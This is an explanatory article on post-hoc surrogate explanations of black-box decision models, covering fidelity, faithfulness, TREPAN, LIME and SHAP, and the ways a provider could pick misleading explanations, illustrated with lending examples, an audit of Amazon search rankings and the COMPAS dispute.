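# Post-hoc explanation models for black-box AI decisions, and the risks when the provider controls the explanation

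## What post-hoc explanations are and why they often come from a second model

A post-hoc explanation explains a machine-learning model's output using a separate procedure, run after the model is finished. Banks, employers and courts score people with models whose workings those people cannot see or cannot follow, so these models are called black boxes. A post-hoc method leaves the black box unchanged. Very often, it adds a second, much simpler model that imitates the first, and the explanation given to the affected person comes from the second model.

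The idea is about thirty years old. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1996) queried a trained neural network and used its answers to build a decision tree, a branching series of tests, that classified cases much as the network did. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around a single decision. A year later, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. In principle, LIME and SHAP work on any model. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) treats both as routine tools for justifying credit decisions.

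### A lender and its applicants

A hypothetical lender uses a secret model to score applicants on income, debt and postcode, then approves or refuses them based on the score. It approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. The difference between the two approval rates, 20 percentage points, is the approval gap, or statistical parity difference.

Group membership is not among the three inputs, but postcode may stand in for it. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to screen applicants in the 1970s and 1980s. The program made no reference to ethnicity, but it still marked down ethnic minorities and women because it picked up the same information from surnames and places of birth. A gap of 20 points does not prove that the lender is doing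 something similar, since the groups may differ in income or debt. However, anyone with the list of decisions can calculate the gap without seeing the model.

The lender's decision model, b, takes an applicant x and gives an output b(x), either "approve" or "refuse". The explanation model, e, takes the same applicant and produces its own answer, e(x), using a rule short enough to read. The explanation model also has its own approval gap, which need not be 20 points, so *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) measures unfairness in both models.

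The lender is the provider, which runs b and supplies the explanation. The recipient is the refused applicant, or someone acting for them. An auditor is an outside party, such as a regulator or researcher, who checks the decisions or the explanations. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, divide the provider's role between a party that creates the decision system and a party that explains it, but add that the two are typically the same organisation.

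Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, point out that the decision model estimates something in the world, here who will repay, while the explanation model e only estimates what the decision model will output. So e could predict the lender's refusals very accurately without showing whether those refusals make sense.

### Complexity and secrecy

The lender may be hiding b from the applicant, or b may be so complex that reading it would not help.

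Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call the second obstacle inscrutability: the rules are too many, too complex and too interdependent for a person to work through. A model becomes harder to follow as the number of inputs grows, and when the relationship between an input and the output is not a straight line, changes direction or jumps suddenly. Inscrutability is distinct from secrecy. A firm may hide that it scores people, or disclose the scoring but hide how it works, and it may have respectable reasons, such as protecting an investment or stopping applicants from gaming the inputs. Selbst and Barocas observe that firms kept such secrets long before machine learning.

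Rudin (2018) makes the same distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An outsider studying a complicated but public model at least knows which variables go in and can analyse the parts, but may not even be able to submit a test case to a simple proprietary one. COMPAS, a commercial tool widely used in US bail and parole decisions, predicts whether a person will be arrested again. Rudin thinks it is a simple proprietary model.

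The two obstacles also reinforce each other. Rudin argues that firms have a motive to make their secret models complicated, because competitors can reverse-engineer a model that uses few inputs. Tschider (2021), in *Beyond the "Black Box"*, describes the opposite direction, from complexity to secrecy. Some systems keep learning after release, and even their creators cannot easily explain them. Tschider calls this "dynamic inscrutability" and regards trade secrecy as the legal protection that naturally goes with it. Firms then also deliberately keep their training data and design choices secret.

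If b were a one-page table of points, the lender could explain its decisions to applicants by publishing the page, and e would serve only to keep the page private. If b were a neural network with millions of parameters, publishing it would barely help them. A lender that offers e "because the model is too complex" is therefore making a factual claim about b, which applicants cannot check while b stays secret.

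### Why a second model does the explaining

Providers and researchers most often give complexity as the reason, since b may contain nothing that a person could read. Rudin, and Babic and Cohen, go further and argue that e must differ from b somewhere, because an explanation that matched b in every possible case would be the same function, and the lender could discard the black box and use the readable version. This argument is sound when b is complicated, but not when b is simple and the lender hides it, because an exact, readable copy could then exist that the lender has chosen not to release.

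Selbst and Barocas describe post-hoc methods as producing "a model of the model." These methods begin only once the original model exists and put no constraints on how developers build it. A lender that has run b for years can therefore add e when a new duty to explain arises, without retraining or replacing anything.

Sometimes the organisation that makes a decision has no access to the model behind it. Selbst and Barocas note that many scoring companies serve other businesses rather than consumers, who often don't know the scores exist. A lender that buys scores from such a vendor may receive little more than a number. Any explanation must then come from the vendor or from a second model that the lender builds to imitate the vendor's. The vendor has little reason to sell a model that is easier to understand because, in Rudin's account, companies that charge for each prediction could lose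 their profits if a simple, open model did the same job.

Another motive is to give reasons without revealing the model. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) study explanations that name a few inputs and withhold the rest. They list five reasons these explanations are popular: firms can make the model as complex as they like; they can protect trade secrets and make gaming harder; the decision subject gets a concrete justification, or instructions for doing better next time; firms can automate the writing of explanations; and the result appears to satisfy the law in both the United States and Europe. Only the third chiefly benefits the decision subject. Barocas and colleagues do not oppose the method, but they warn that whoever picks the inputs to disclose has power over the person reading the explanation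 and may use it in their own interest.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

How good is the imitation? The usual measure is fidelity, the share of cases in which the two models give the same answer:

fidelity = (number of cases with e(x) = b(x)) ÷ (number of cases)

If e and b agree on 180 of the lender's 200 applicants, fidelity is 90%. When the outputs are scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) measures fidelity as one minus the average relative error. For example, a score of 570 from e against 600 from b counts as 0.95.

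Fidelity measures how often an explanation model agrees with the model it explains, while accuracy measures how often a model is correct. Craven and Shavlik reported both for their tree. On a set of DNA sequences, it classified 87.6% of test cases correctly and agreed with the network on 85.7%. On heart-disease records, its accuracy was lower, at 81.8%, but its fidelity was much higher, at 94.1%.

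Fidelity also depends on which cases are included. Suppose a different lender refuses only 2 applicants in 100. An e that approves everybody would reach 98% fidelity and explain none of the refusals. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, reports that some researchers compute fidelity separately for each outcome when data are this lopsided. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) found a related problem with LIME on Adult, a standard data set. Across 250 explained cases, the simple model matched the original markedly less well close to the case being explained than over the wider neighbourhood on which researchers would normally score it.

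Rudin objects that at 90% fidelity, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. The applicant may notice these errors, because e would output "approve" when she was refused. An error is much harder to spot when e outputs the same decision as the decision model but gives the wrong grounds for it. This is the problem of faithfulness, or whether an explanation names what the decision model relied on.

Suppose that b decides by postcode alone, refusing everyone from certain districts where most people earn less than £30,000, while e is the rule "refuse if income is below £30,000". Of the 100 applicants whom the lender refused, 95 fall below the income line, as do 5 of the 100 whom it approved. The two models therefore agree on 190 of 200 cases, a fidelity of 95%. A refused applicant reads that her income was too low, finds a better-paid job, applies again from the same address and is refused again.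 Because income and postcode are correlated among real applicants, the lender's records hold few cases on which the two models disagree. Testing b on made-up applicants with high incomes and postcodes in the refused districts would reveal the difference, but that requires access to b.

The same mistake can also work against a provider. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history, so ProPublica's model could match the scores and still misdescribe how they arise. This objection seems right, but it does not affect ProPublica's other finding, cited by Guidotti and colleagues, because that finding needs only scores and outcomes: COMPAS labelled black people who did not reoffend as high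 risk twice as often as white people who did not.

More recent work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined when an open model can stand in for a closed one, and found that matching predictions did not mean the same inputs mattered to both models.

Testing faithfulness means changing the inputs. One approach, which *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) lists separately from fidelity, removes the inputs that the explanation identified as important and checks how the black box's output changes. Different tests can disagree, however. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three. One deletes the inputs named in the explanation and counts a fall in the score as evidence of faithfulness, while another keeps only those inputs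 and checks that the score stays about the same. If income and postcode carry the same information and the black box can use either, deleting income barely changes the score, so an explanation that names income does badly on the first test. Keeping only income preserves the score, so the same explanation does well on the second. The paper shows that any two of its three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and concludes that choosing a test is not a neutral technical step. It also notes that some researchers use "fidelity" as a synonym for faithfulness, so a provider that advertises high fidelity may mean either.

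### Whole models and single decisions

A global explanation covers the decision model's behaviour for everyone, such as "This lender mostly refuses people whose debts exceed half their income." A local explanation covers one decision, such as "Your debt was the main reason for your refusal." *Why Should I Trust You?* warns that neither kind implies the other, since an input that matters a great deal overall may not matter for a particular applicant, and an input that matters for one applicant may not matter overall. Selbst and Barocas worry that people take the reasons for one decision as a general rule and apply them to neighbours whose cases the model treats quite differently.

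Most explanations that providers can offer for a complicated model are local because, according to Bordt and colleagues, there is no general way to summarise everything a black box does. It is unclear how much local explanations can convey. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reports that SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. The paper conjectures informally that useful local explanations exist for every case only if the decision model is itself simple.

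Some decision models don't need a second model to explain them. If the lender's entire policy were "refuse when debt exceeds half of income", that sentence would be both the model and the explanation. Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, rules and linear models as the types that researchers generally accept as interpretable. Size also matters. Babic and Cohen place models on a spectrum from a two-variable formula to a deep neural network, and doubt that anyone can draw an exact boundary between those that are interpretable and those that aren't.

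### Cooperative and adversarial uses

The lender's own data scientists may use e to find out why b behaves oddly with self-employed applicants. They want the truth about b, can examine it directly, and can try something else if e misleads them. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context, meaning that everyone involved has the same goal. Their other examples are scientific research and, up to a point, medical diagnosis, where a company that builds a tool to detect skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand it.

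When a refusal is contested, by contrast, the applicant suspects discrimination and wants grounds for a challenge, and the lender knows that whatever it writes may be used in a complaint. Bordt and colleagues argue that in this adversarial context the provider has no incentive to reveal how the system really works and a strong incentive to make the decision hard to contest. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) similarly argues that an institution may prefer to hide its errors because admitting them risks lost trust or legal liability.

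This argument is about incentives and does not show that lenders give misleading explanations. Lenders have other incentives too, such as keeping good customers and avoiding trouble with regulators. Bordt and colleagues nonetheless conclude that local post-hoc explanations are "pointless or even harmful" in adversarial contexts. Their conclusion depends not only on opposed interests, but also on several different explanations of the same refusal being technically defensible and the recipient being unable to tell why the provider picked the one in the letter.

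## Training a simple model to imitate the whole decision model

A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates a black box on every kind of case, while a local surrogate imitates it only on cases similar to the one being explained. A lender could print its global surrogate on one page and give it to all applicants as a rough description of how it decides. How closely the surrogate matches the black box depends on which cases the lender used to build it and how short the lender wanted it to be.

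### The procedure

Suppose the lender's staff want a surrogate, e, for their secret model, b.

1. They choose a set of cases, which can be past applicants, invented ones or a mixture.
2. They run b on every case and record whether it approves or refuses.
3. They treat b's answers as the correct ones. Whether past applicants repaid their loans doesn't matter here.
4. They fit a readable model to those answers. It may be a decision tree, a rule list (if-then rules that a reader works through in order until one applies) or a linear model, which adds up points for each input.
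5. They run both models on fresh cases and count how often the answers match.

The last step needs fresh cases because a large enough tree can memorise the old ones by giving each applicant a separate branch. It would then match b perfectly on those applicants but might match it poorly on new ones.

Some decision models output scores instead of yes-or-no answers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates data protection in the UK, and the ICO's *Annexe 3* suggests measuring the match between scores with R²:

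R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between b's scores and e's scores) ÷ (sum of squared differences between b's scores and their average)

Say the black-box model b gives three applicants scores of 500, 600 and 700, and the simple model e gives them 520, 600 and 680. The squared differences between the two models' scores add up to 800, and the squared differences between b's scores and their mean add up to 20,000. R² is therefore 1 − 800/20,000 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. But if the lender approves everyone who scores at least 690, the third applicant gets a loan under b and a refusal under e. R² can be high even when the models disagree about applicants near the cut-off, where small differences in score change people's outcomes.

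### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik built an early version of this procedure, an algorithm named TREPAN that turns neural networks into decision trees. Its main novelty was that it could invent as many cases as it needed and query the network about them. A program that grows a tree from a fixed set of records soon runs short of data, because every test divides the records and the lowest branches may rest on a handful of people. At a branch for people with incomes below £30,000, for example, TREPAN would invent more cases in that income range, get the network's decisions on them and use the results to choose the next test. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before adding each test.

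TREPAN invents cases by drawing each input separately, at roughly the frequencies found in the training data, so some cases combine values that rarely occur together in real people, such as a high income and a home in a poor district. These cases can separate the effects of two inputs that normally move together. However, the network's training data may have included hardly anyone like this, so its outputs for these cases could be arbitrary.

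The algorithm also has to decide where to grow the tree next. It gives each branch a priority:

priority = share of cases that reach the branch × (1 − fidelity on those cases)

Suppose 40% of cases reach one branch, where the tree already agrees with the network 90% of the time. Its priority is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Another branch receives 5% of cases and agrees with the network on only half of them, so its priority is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. TREPAN expands the larger branch first. This is a sensible way to raise overall fidelity, but a small branch may be expanded late, or not at all if the tree reaches its size limit first, even when the tree disagrees with the network on half the cases there.

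Craven and Shavlik set that limit at 15 tests. Within it, fidelity on four data sets ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. The trees also predicted the true outcomes better than trees learned directly from the data by C4.5, a standard program, although the difference was not statistically significant on one data set. In recognising protein-coding DNA, TREPAN used 10 tests, compared with an average of 155 for C4.5, and agreed with the network on 92.4% of cases.

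So a small surrogate can closely imitate a model. The number of tests somewhat understates the complexity of TREPAN's tree, because one test can combine several conditions, such as "at least two of these three are true", and its 10 tests contained 36 conditions. Craven and Shavlik measured comprehensibility by size and did not check whether people understood the trees. They also warned that in some domains only a very large tree would describe a network with high fidelity. In those domains, a provider has to choose between a surrogate that people can read and one that usually matches the model.

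### Ten applicants

In this example, the lender's secret model approves people who earn at least £30,000, except in Northside, where it refuses everyone. The staff want a surrogate with a single test, and they try "approve if income is at least £30,000".

| Applicant | Income | District | Lender's model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £58,000 | Southside | approve | approve |
| 2 | £49,000 | Southside | approve | approve |
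| 3 | £45,000 | Southside | approve | approve |
| 4 | £38,000 | Southside | approve | approve |
| 5 | £34,000 | Southside | approve | approve |
| 6 | £31,000 | Southside | approve | approve |
| 7 | £27,000 | Southside | refuse | refuse |
| 8 | £24,000 | Northside | refuse | refuse |
| 9 | £19,000 | Northside | refuse | refuse |
| 10 | £41,000 | Northside | refuse | **approve** |

The surrogate matches the lender's decision for nine of the ten applicants, so its fidelity is 90%. It gets applicant 10 wrong, whom the lender refused because of her postcode. She has more reason than anyone else in the table to want an explanation, but the one the surrogate produces for her is wrong. Six of the nine matches are approvals, which few people ask a lender to justify. For the four refusals, fidelity is only 75%.

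Even that figure overstates how well the surrogate explains the lender's decisions. The surrogate correctly predicts the refusals of applicants 8 and 9, but if either raised their income to £30,000, the lender would still refuse them because they live in Northside. Of the four people refused, only applicant 7 gets an explanation that is both correct and useful.

The staff could instead have chosen the rule "Approve if the applicant lives in Southside", which also matches the lender on nine out of ten applicants and is wrong only about applicant 7. This surrogate suggests that the lender decides by postcode, while the other suggests that it decides by income, yet both have the same fidelity. If the staff allowed two tests, they could combine the rules and match the lender on all ten. With only one test, they have to leave out one of the lender's two grounds for refusal, and they can't use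 fidelity to choose which.

The choice of cases matters as much. Seven of the ten applicants earn at least £30,000 and three live in Northside. If the staff invented new cases as TREPAN does, by drawing income and district separately, 21% would be high earners from Northside (70% × 30%). The income surrogate is wrong about all of these cases, so its fidelity would drop to 79%. The postcode surrogate's fidelity would drop by the same amount, because it is wrong about low earners from Southside, who would make up another 21%. Fidelity this low would strongly suggest that one test is not enough.

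At another lender, high earners from Northside might be only 1 applicant in 100. If its staff tested the income surrogate on real applicants, it would score 99% and still be wrong about every one of those people. Either choice of test cases is defensible, because testing on real applicants shows how often the surrogate will be wrong in practice, while testing on invented ones better reveals what the decision model responds to.

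### Same answers by different routes

Statisticians have a way to measure how differently two equally good models work. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines a model's reliance on an input as the factor by which its error grows when someone scrambles that input:

reliance = error after scrambling the input ÷ error before

The income surrogate's error is the share of applicants on whom it disagrees with the lender, which is 10% before scrambling. Scrambling incomes gives each applicant the income of a randomly chosen person. The surrogate then approves a random 70% of applicants, while the lender's decisions stay at 60% approvals and 40% refusals. The surrogate wrongly refuses 18% of applicants (60% × 30%) and wrongly approves 28% (40% × 70%). Its error rises to 46%, so its reliance on income is 4.6 (46% ÷ 10%). Scrambling postcodes does not change the error, because the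 surrogate does not use them, so its reliance on postcode is 1. For the postcode surrogate, reliance is 1 on income and 4.6 on postcode.

Surrogates with 90% fidelity can therefore rely on postcode anywhere from not at all to very heavily. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* recommends studying a whole class of models and reporting the range of reliance among those that predict well, rather than a single model's figure. It notes that wide ranges are common when two inputs carry overlapping information, because a model can then predict well using either. The paper also offers a stricter measure, which shuffles an input only among people who are alike in other respects. If the staff shuffle incomes only within each district, the income surrogate's reliance on income falls from 4.6 to about 2.7, because postcode carries some of the same information about the lender's decisions.

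Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It applies to any surrogate, including those that a provider's critics build.

### Imitating Amazon's search rankings

Outsiders usually have to skip the second step of the procedure because they cannot query the decision model. Instead, they collect decisions it has already made and fit a model to those. For The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its "Brands" in Search Results* (2021), for example, reporters ran thousands of popular searches on Amazon and kept the 3,492 that returned at least one of Amazon's own brands or exclusive products on the first page. These products made up 5.8% of the listings but took the top spot in 19.5% of the searches. Competing brands made up 76.9% of the listings and took the top spot in 20.8% of the searches. Sponsored listings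 took it in the remaining 59.7%.

The Markup then trained a model to predict which product Amazon would put first. Whether a product was an Amazon brand mattered far more to the predictions than its star rating, number of reviews or any other factor tested. That factor alone correctly predicted the top product 70% of the time. Amazon denied favouring its brands and said the listings it labels "featured from our brands" are "merchandising placements", not search results.

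*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with The Markup's data. The model was given the top two results from a search and had to pick which one Amazon had ranked first. The Markup had used a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is too complicated to read. An auditor who imitates Amazon's ranking with a random forest therefore has to explain the imitation too, for example with SHAP, and both the imitation and its explanation can introduce errors.

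Rawal and colleagues compared five imitation models: two random forests with different settings and three versions of logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability. The weights below show how much each model relies on an input overall, scaled so that all of a model's weights add up to 1.

| Imitation model | Accuracy | Weight on "Amazon brand" | Next-largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
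| Random forest, The Markup's settings | 69% | 0.853 | reviews, 0.055 |
| Random forest, default settings | 69% | 0.255 | reviews, 0.246 |
| Logistic regression | 71% | 0.650 | sold by Amazon, 0.177 |
| Logistic regression that drops weak inputs | 72% | 1.000 | none |
| Logistic regression that shrinks all weights | 69% | 0.587 | sold by Amazon, 0.245 |

The models are about equally accurate, but they conflict on which features matter. One gives brand all the weight. The forest with default settings gives brand only slightly more weight than the number of reviews, and it gives a weight of 0.233 to a column of random noise, which cannot have influenced Amazon. Forests and regressions calculate weights differently, so their weights can only be compared loosely. But that doesn't explain why the two forests differ, and the SHAP explanations of the five models also conflicted.

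Rawal and colleagues conclude that a company could contest such an audit by producing a different but equally accurate imitation model. This is true of most of the findings, but the company would struggle to contest the main one, because all five models rank brand first and the counts of top spots don't depend on any model. The most accurate of the five uses only brand, so these data give little reason to believe any particular account of the other inputs.

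Rawal and colleagues wrote the paper to promote their own method, which fits a simple additive model directly to Amazon's recorded rankings. This method puts "sold by Amazon" second, which they present as an insight that the imitation models had obscured. But two of their own logistic regressions also put it second. The new method gives a single answer because they fixed the model's form in advance. That removes one source of dispute, but it doesn't reveal which inputs Amazon's system uses.

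Amazon's denial also leaves open the possibility that a separate merchandising rule fills some top spots. If so, The Markup's model was imitating both that rule and the ranking program, so it could correctly predict what shoppers see but misrepresent how the ranking program works.

### The COMPAS dispute

The argument over COMPAS, a risk score used in US bail and parole decisions, is also about what people can prove by fitting a model to its scores. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and fitted a logistic regression to those of 6,172 defendants. The regression predicted whether COMPAS had rated a person medium or high risk, rather than low, from race, age, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended within two years.

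With all those factors held constant, ProPublica found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, and 77% more likely for violent crime. The 45% can be reproduced from the published coefficients. For a white man aged 25 to 45 who has no prior offences, faces a felony charge and does not reoffend, the regression gives a 17.9% chance of a higher score. For a black man with the same record, it gives 25.9%, which is 45% higher. If both men have five prior offences, the chances are 45.5% and 57.4%, and the black man's is 26% higher. The 45% therefore applies to one kind of defendant, though the regression gives black defendants a higher chance than otherwise identical white defendants in every case.

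ProPublica had little alternative to this approach because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, would not release its calculations, which it called proprietary. Northpointe disputed the analysis. ProPublica reported that the scores come from 137 questions, none of which are about race, so the dispute is about whether other answers stand in for race after accounting for age and criminal history.

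Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, repeated ProPublica's regression and also found a large, statistically significant coefficient for race. They disagreed with ProPublica about what the coefficient meant, since race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data. For every model they built with race, they found another without it that was almost as accurate.

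Rudin and colleagues partially reconstructed COMPAS. Northpointe's documentation describes the score as a weighted sum that includes age. If so, the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belong to people with no criminal record, should fall along a straight line. Rudin and colleagues found a bent line instead. The lowest scores drop by about 0.056 points per year of age until 33, by 0.032 until 50 and by 0.021 after that. They subtracted this age effect and trained four types of model to predict the remainder, with and without race. Leaving race out made the predictions only slightly worse. In the most accurate models of the general risk score, the typical error rose from 0.506 to 0.520. From these results, they hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

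Rudin and colleagues also say that ProPublica wrongly assumed a linear effect of age. The regression that ProPublica published sorts people into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45. A similar objection still applies, because the middle band is wide. Rudin and colleagues estimate that a 26-year-old scores about 0.7 points higher than a 44-year-old with the same record, and a regression that treats the two as the same age may attribute some of that difference to race.

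The reconstruction also has serious gaps. Rudin and colleagues lacked all 12 questionnaire items on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse, and they acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their hypotheses. They suspect that COMPAS may rely on questions such as how hard a person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, which could itself introduce bias. Leaving out race made the predictions slightly worse in all eight of their comparisons, which fits a weak dependence on race better than no dependence.

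Dong and Rudin (2019) repeat the criticism in *Variable Importance Clouds*, calling ProPublica's conclusion unwarranted because other models might explain COMPAS well without race. Their evidence is indirect, because their experiment studied models that predict reoffending rather than COMPAS scores. They found good models that did not rely on race, and race tended to matter only in models that gave little weight to criminal history.

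Rudin and colleagues are right that ProPublica's regression cannot show what COMPAS computes. Their own result is limited in the same way, because an accurate model without race shows only that race is unnecessary for predicting the scores. COMPAS could still be using substitutes for race. ProPublica's finding does hold as a description of the scores. Among defendants with similar records on the factors ProPublica measured, COMPAS rated black people as higher risk more often. A defendant might reasonably object to that result whatever the formula is, but the company would need a different defence against that objection than against a claim that the formula uses race.

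### Whether an imperfect copy is worth having

Rudin argues that a perfect surrogate would make the original model unnecessary, while an imperfect one is wrong about somebody. In the example of the ten applicants, the surrogate with two tests is identical to the lender's model, so the lender could publish it and stop using the black box. The surrogate with one test is wrong about applicant 10. Rudin adds that people who cannot tell which explanations are wrong have no basis for trusting any of them or the black box they explain. Staff looking for faults also have two models to check instead of one.

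The usual reply is that an approximation can still be informative. The ICO's *Annexe 3* describes surrogates as good for diagnosing and improving a model, and says they can help to expose bias and overfitting, where a model has learned the quirks of its training data. Even a surrogate's errors are useful for this work. If the lender's staff looked into why the income surrogate failed on applicant 10, they would soon discover the rule about Northside, because they have access to b. Applicant 10 has only the surrogate and her refusal, so she can see that something is wrong but can't find out what it is.

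Rudin accepts part of this reply. She writes that many explanation methods produce useful "summary statistics of predictions", which she would call summaries or trends. "Most applicants we refuse earn less than £30,000" is a true and useful summary of the ten decisions. "We refuse applicants who earn less than £30,000" could lead readers to believe that nothing else counts. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what a provider may claim for a surrogate, and whether a summary is enough for someone who has been refused a loan or lost their liberty. It usually isn't, because a summary can be accurate about the group without explaining that person's case.

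The ICO takes a position between the two. It uses the term "supplementary" for surrogates and all other tools that explain a black box from outside. The ICO's *Task 3* tells organisations that process social or demographic data to avoid black boxes where they can, and notes that standards in lending largely require transparent models. Organisations that still use a black box should do so only if supplementary tools can give the people affected meaningful information about the reasons for a decision. The ICO cautions that these tools are often "imperfect approximations" and that relying on them too heavily may mislead. It recommends fidelity as a suitable primary goal, and its checklist asks organisations to tell their staff and the people affected clearly that the tools do not give a full picture.

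This advice is reasonable apart from one inconsistency. *Task 3* defines fidelity as accurately approximating the system's behaviour, but its checklist calls for a close approximation of "the logic behind" that behaviour. The income and postcode surrogates approximate the lender's behaviour equally well, but each misses half of the logic behind it. A lender could therefore report 90% fidelity, add a notice that the explanation is approximate, and still send applicant 10 a page that never mentions her postcode.

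## Explaining a single decision with local models, feature attributions and counterfactuals

The income surrogate gave applicant 10 the wrong reason for her refusal because it used one test to describe the lender's decisions about everyone. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search are local methods, so they only have to explain the decision about her. A counterfactual search looks for a small change to her application that would have led to approval. All three methods run the decision model on altered copies of the application, so whoever produces the explanation must be able to query the model but doesn't need to see its internal workings.

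### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* defines LIME's explanation of a case x as the simple model e that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(b, e, π) + Ω(e)

L is the loss, which measures how badly e imitates the decision model b near x. Ω is a penalty that grows with the complexity of e. To calculate the loss, LIME takes a set of altered copies of x, squares the gap between the two models' outputs on each copy z, and multiplies it by a weight for nearness:

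L = sum over all copies z of π(z) × (b(z) − e(z))²

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)

D(x, z) is the distance between the copy and the original, and the width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A copy at distance σ has a weight of about 0.37, and one at 2σ about 0.02.

The procedure has four steps.

1. Sample: LIME makes N altered copies of the case by switching off a random selection of its inputs. With text, this means deleting words. With an image, it means greying out patches.
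2. Query: it runs b on every copy and records the output.
3. Weight: it gives each copy its weight π(z), so the copies closest to the original count most.
4. Fit: it picks at most K inputs and fits a linear model to b's outputs using only those. The resulting weights, one per input, are the explanation.

K is the maximum number of inputs in the explanation. LIME enforces this limit through Ω, which is zero for a model with K inputs or fewer and infinite for one with more. Increasing N, the number of copies, reduces random variation between runs but requires more queries. With 5,000 copies, explaining one output of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while doing the same for a large image network took about ten minutes.

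The width σ is harder to choose. Suppose an applicant has three credit accounts, and the lender's model gives approval probabilities of 40% for people like her with one account, 50% with two, 55% with three, 60% with four and 10% with five. For numerical inputs like this, LIME can vary the number itself instead of switching the input off. If it queries each of the five values once with σ = 0.5, the fitted line rises by 5 percentage points per account. With σ = 2, the drop at five accounts gets enough weight that the line falls by 3.2 points per account. Each line is the best fit for its own neighbourhood, so the choice of σ determines whether the explanation suggests that another account would help or hurt her.

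*Why Should I Trust You?* acknowledges two other limits. First, on-off switches cannot express some patterns. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch of the image is responsible. Second, if b is highly nonlinear even close to x, there may be no linear model that describes it well. LIME can measure how well its linear model fits b on the sampled copies, and the paper suggests showing this to the user. A provider could therefore warn a recipient when an explanation fits badly, but the method does not require it to.

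LIME is most convincing as a tool for developers. In one of the paper's examples, a program that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism was 94% accurate on test data. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them about atheism. The word came from the format of the messages and had nothing to do with religion. Even a rough explanation is useful here, because a developer can check the word in the data and retrain the program.

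### SHAP

SHAP borrows a formula from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In Lundberg and Lee (2017), *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. The attribution to input i is

φᵢ = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

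Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is its size. The term v(S) is the model's expected output if only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when i becomes known too. This change can depend on which inputs were already known, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the inputs could become known. The first bracket is the share of those orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

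Suppose an applicant has a low income and lives in Northside. The model's approval probability is 0.50 given no information about her, 0.40 given only her income, 0.30 given only her postcode, and 0.10 given both.

| Order | Change due to income | Change due to postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 |
| Postcode first | 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20 | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 |
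| Average | −0.15 | −0.25 |

Income receives −0.15 and postcode −0.25, which add up to the whole fall of 0.40.

Most models cannot run with an input left blank, so "knowing only her income" needs a definition. SHAP fills the gap with values from reference data, a set of other cases. Suppose the reference data consist of four people, one of each kind below, and the model gives them these approval probabilities:

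| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| High income | 0.50 | 0.70 |

SHAP calculates the output for her income alone by keeping her low income and substituting each of the four people's postcodes in turn. Two live in Northside and two in Southside, so the average output is (0.10 + 0.70) ÷ 2 = 0.40. Keeping her postcode and substituting the four incomes gives an average of (0.10 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.30. The average output over all four people is 0.50. Different reference data would change these averages and therefore the attributions.

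Lundberg and Lee prove that only the Shapley formula meets three conditions. The attributions plus the model's average output must equal its output for the case. An input that is missing from the case must receive zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs, that input's attribution must not fall. This uniqueness is often given as a reason to use Shapley values, but it holds only after someone has chosen how to fill in missing inputs, and the conditions don't determine that choice.

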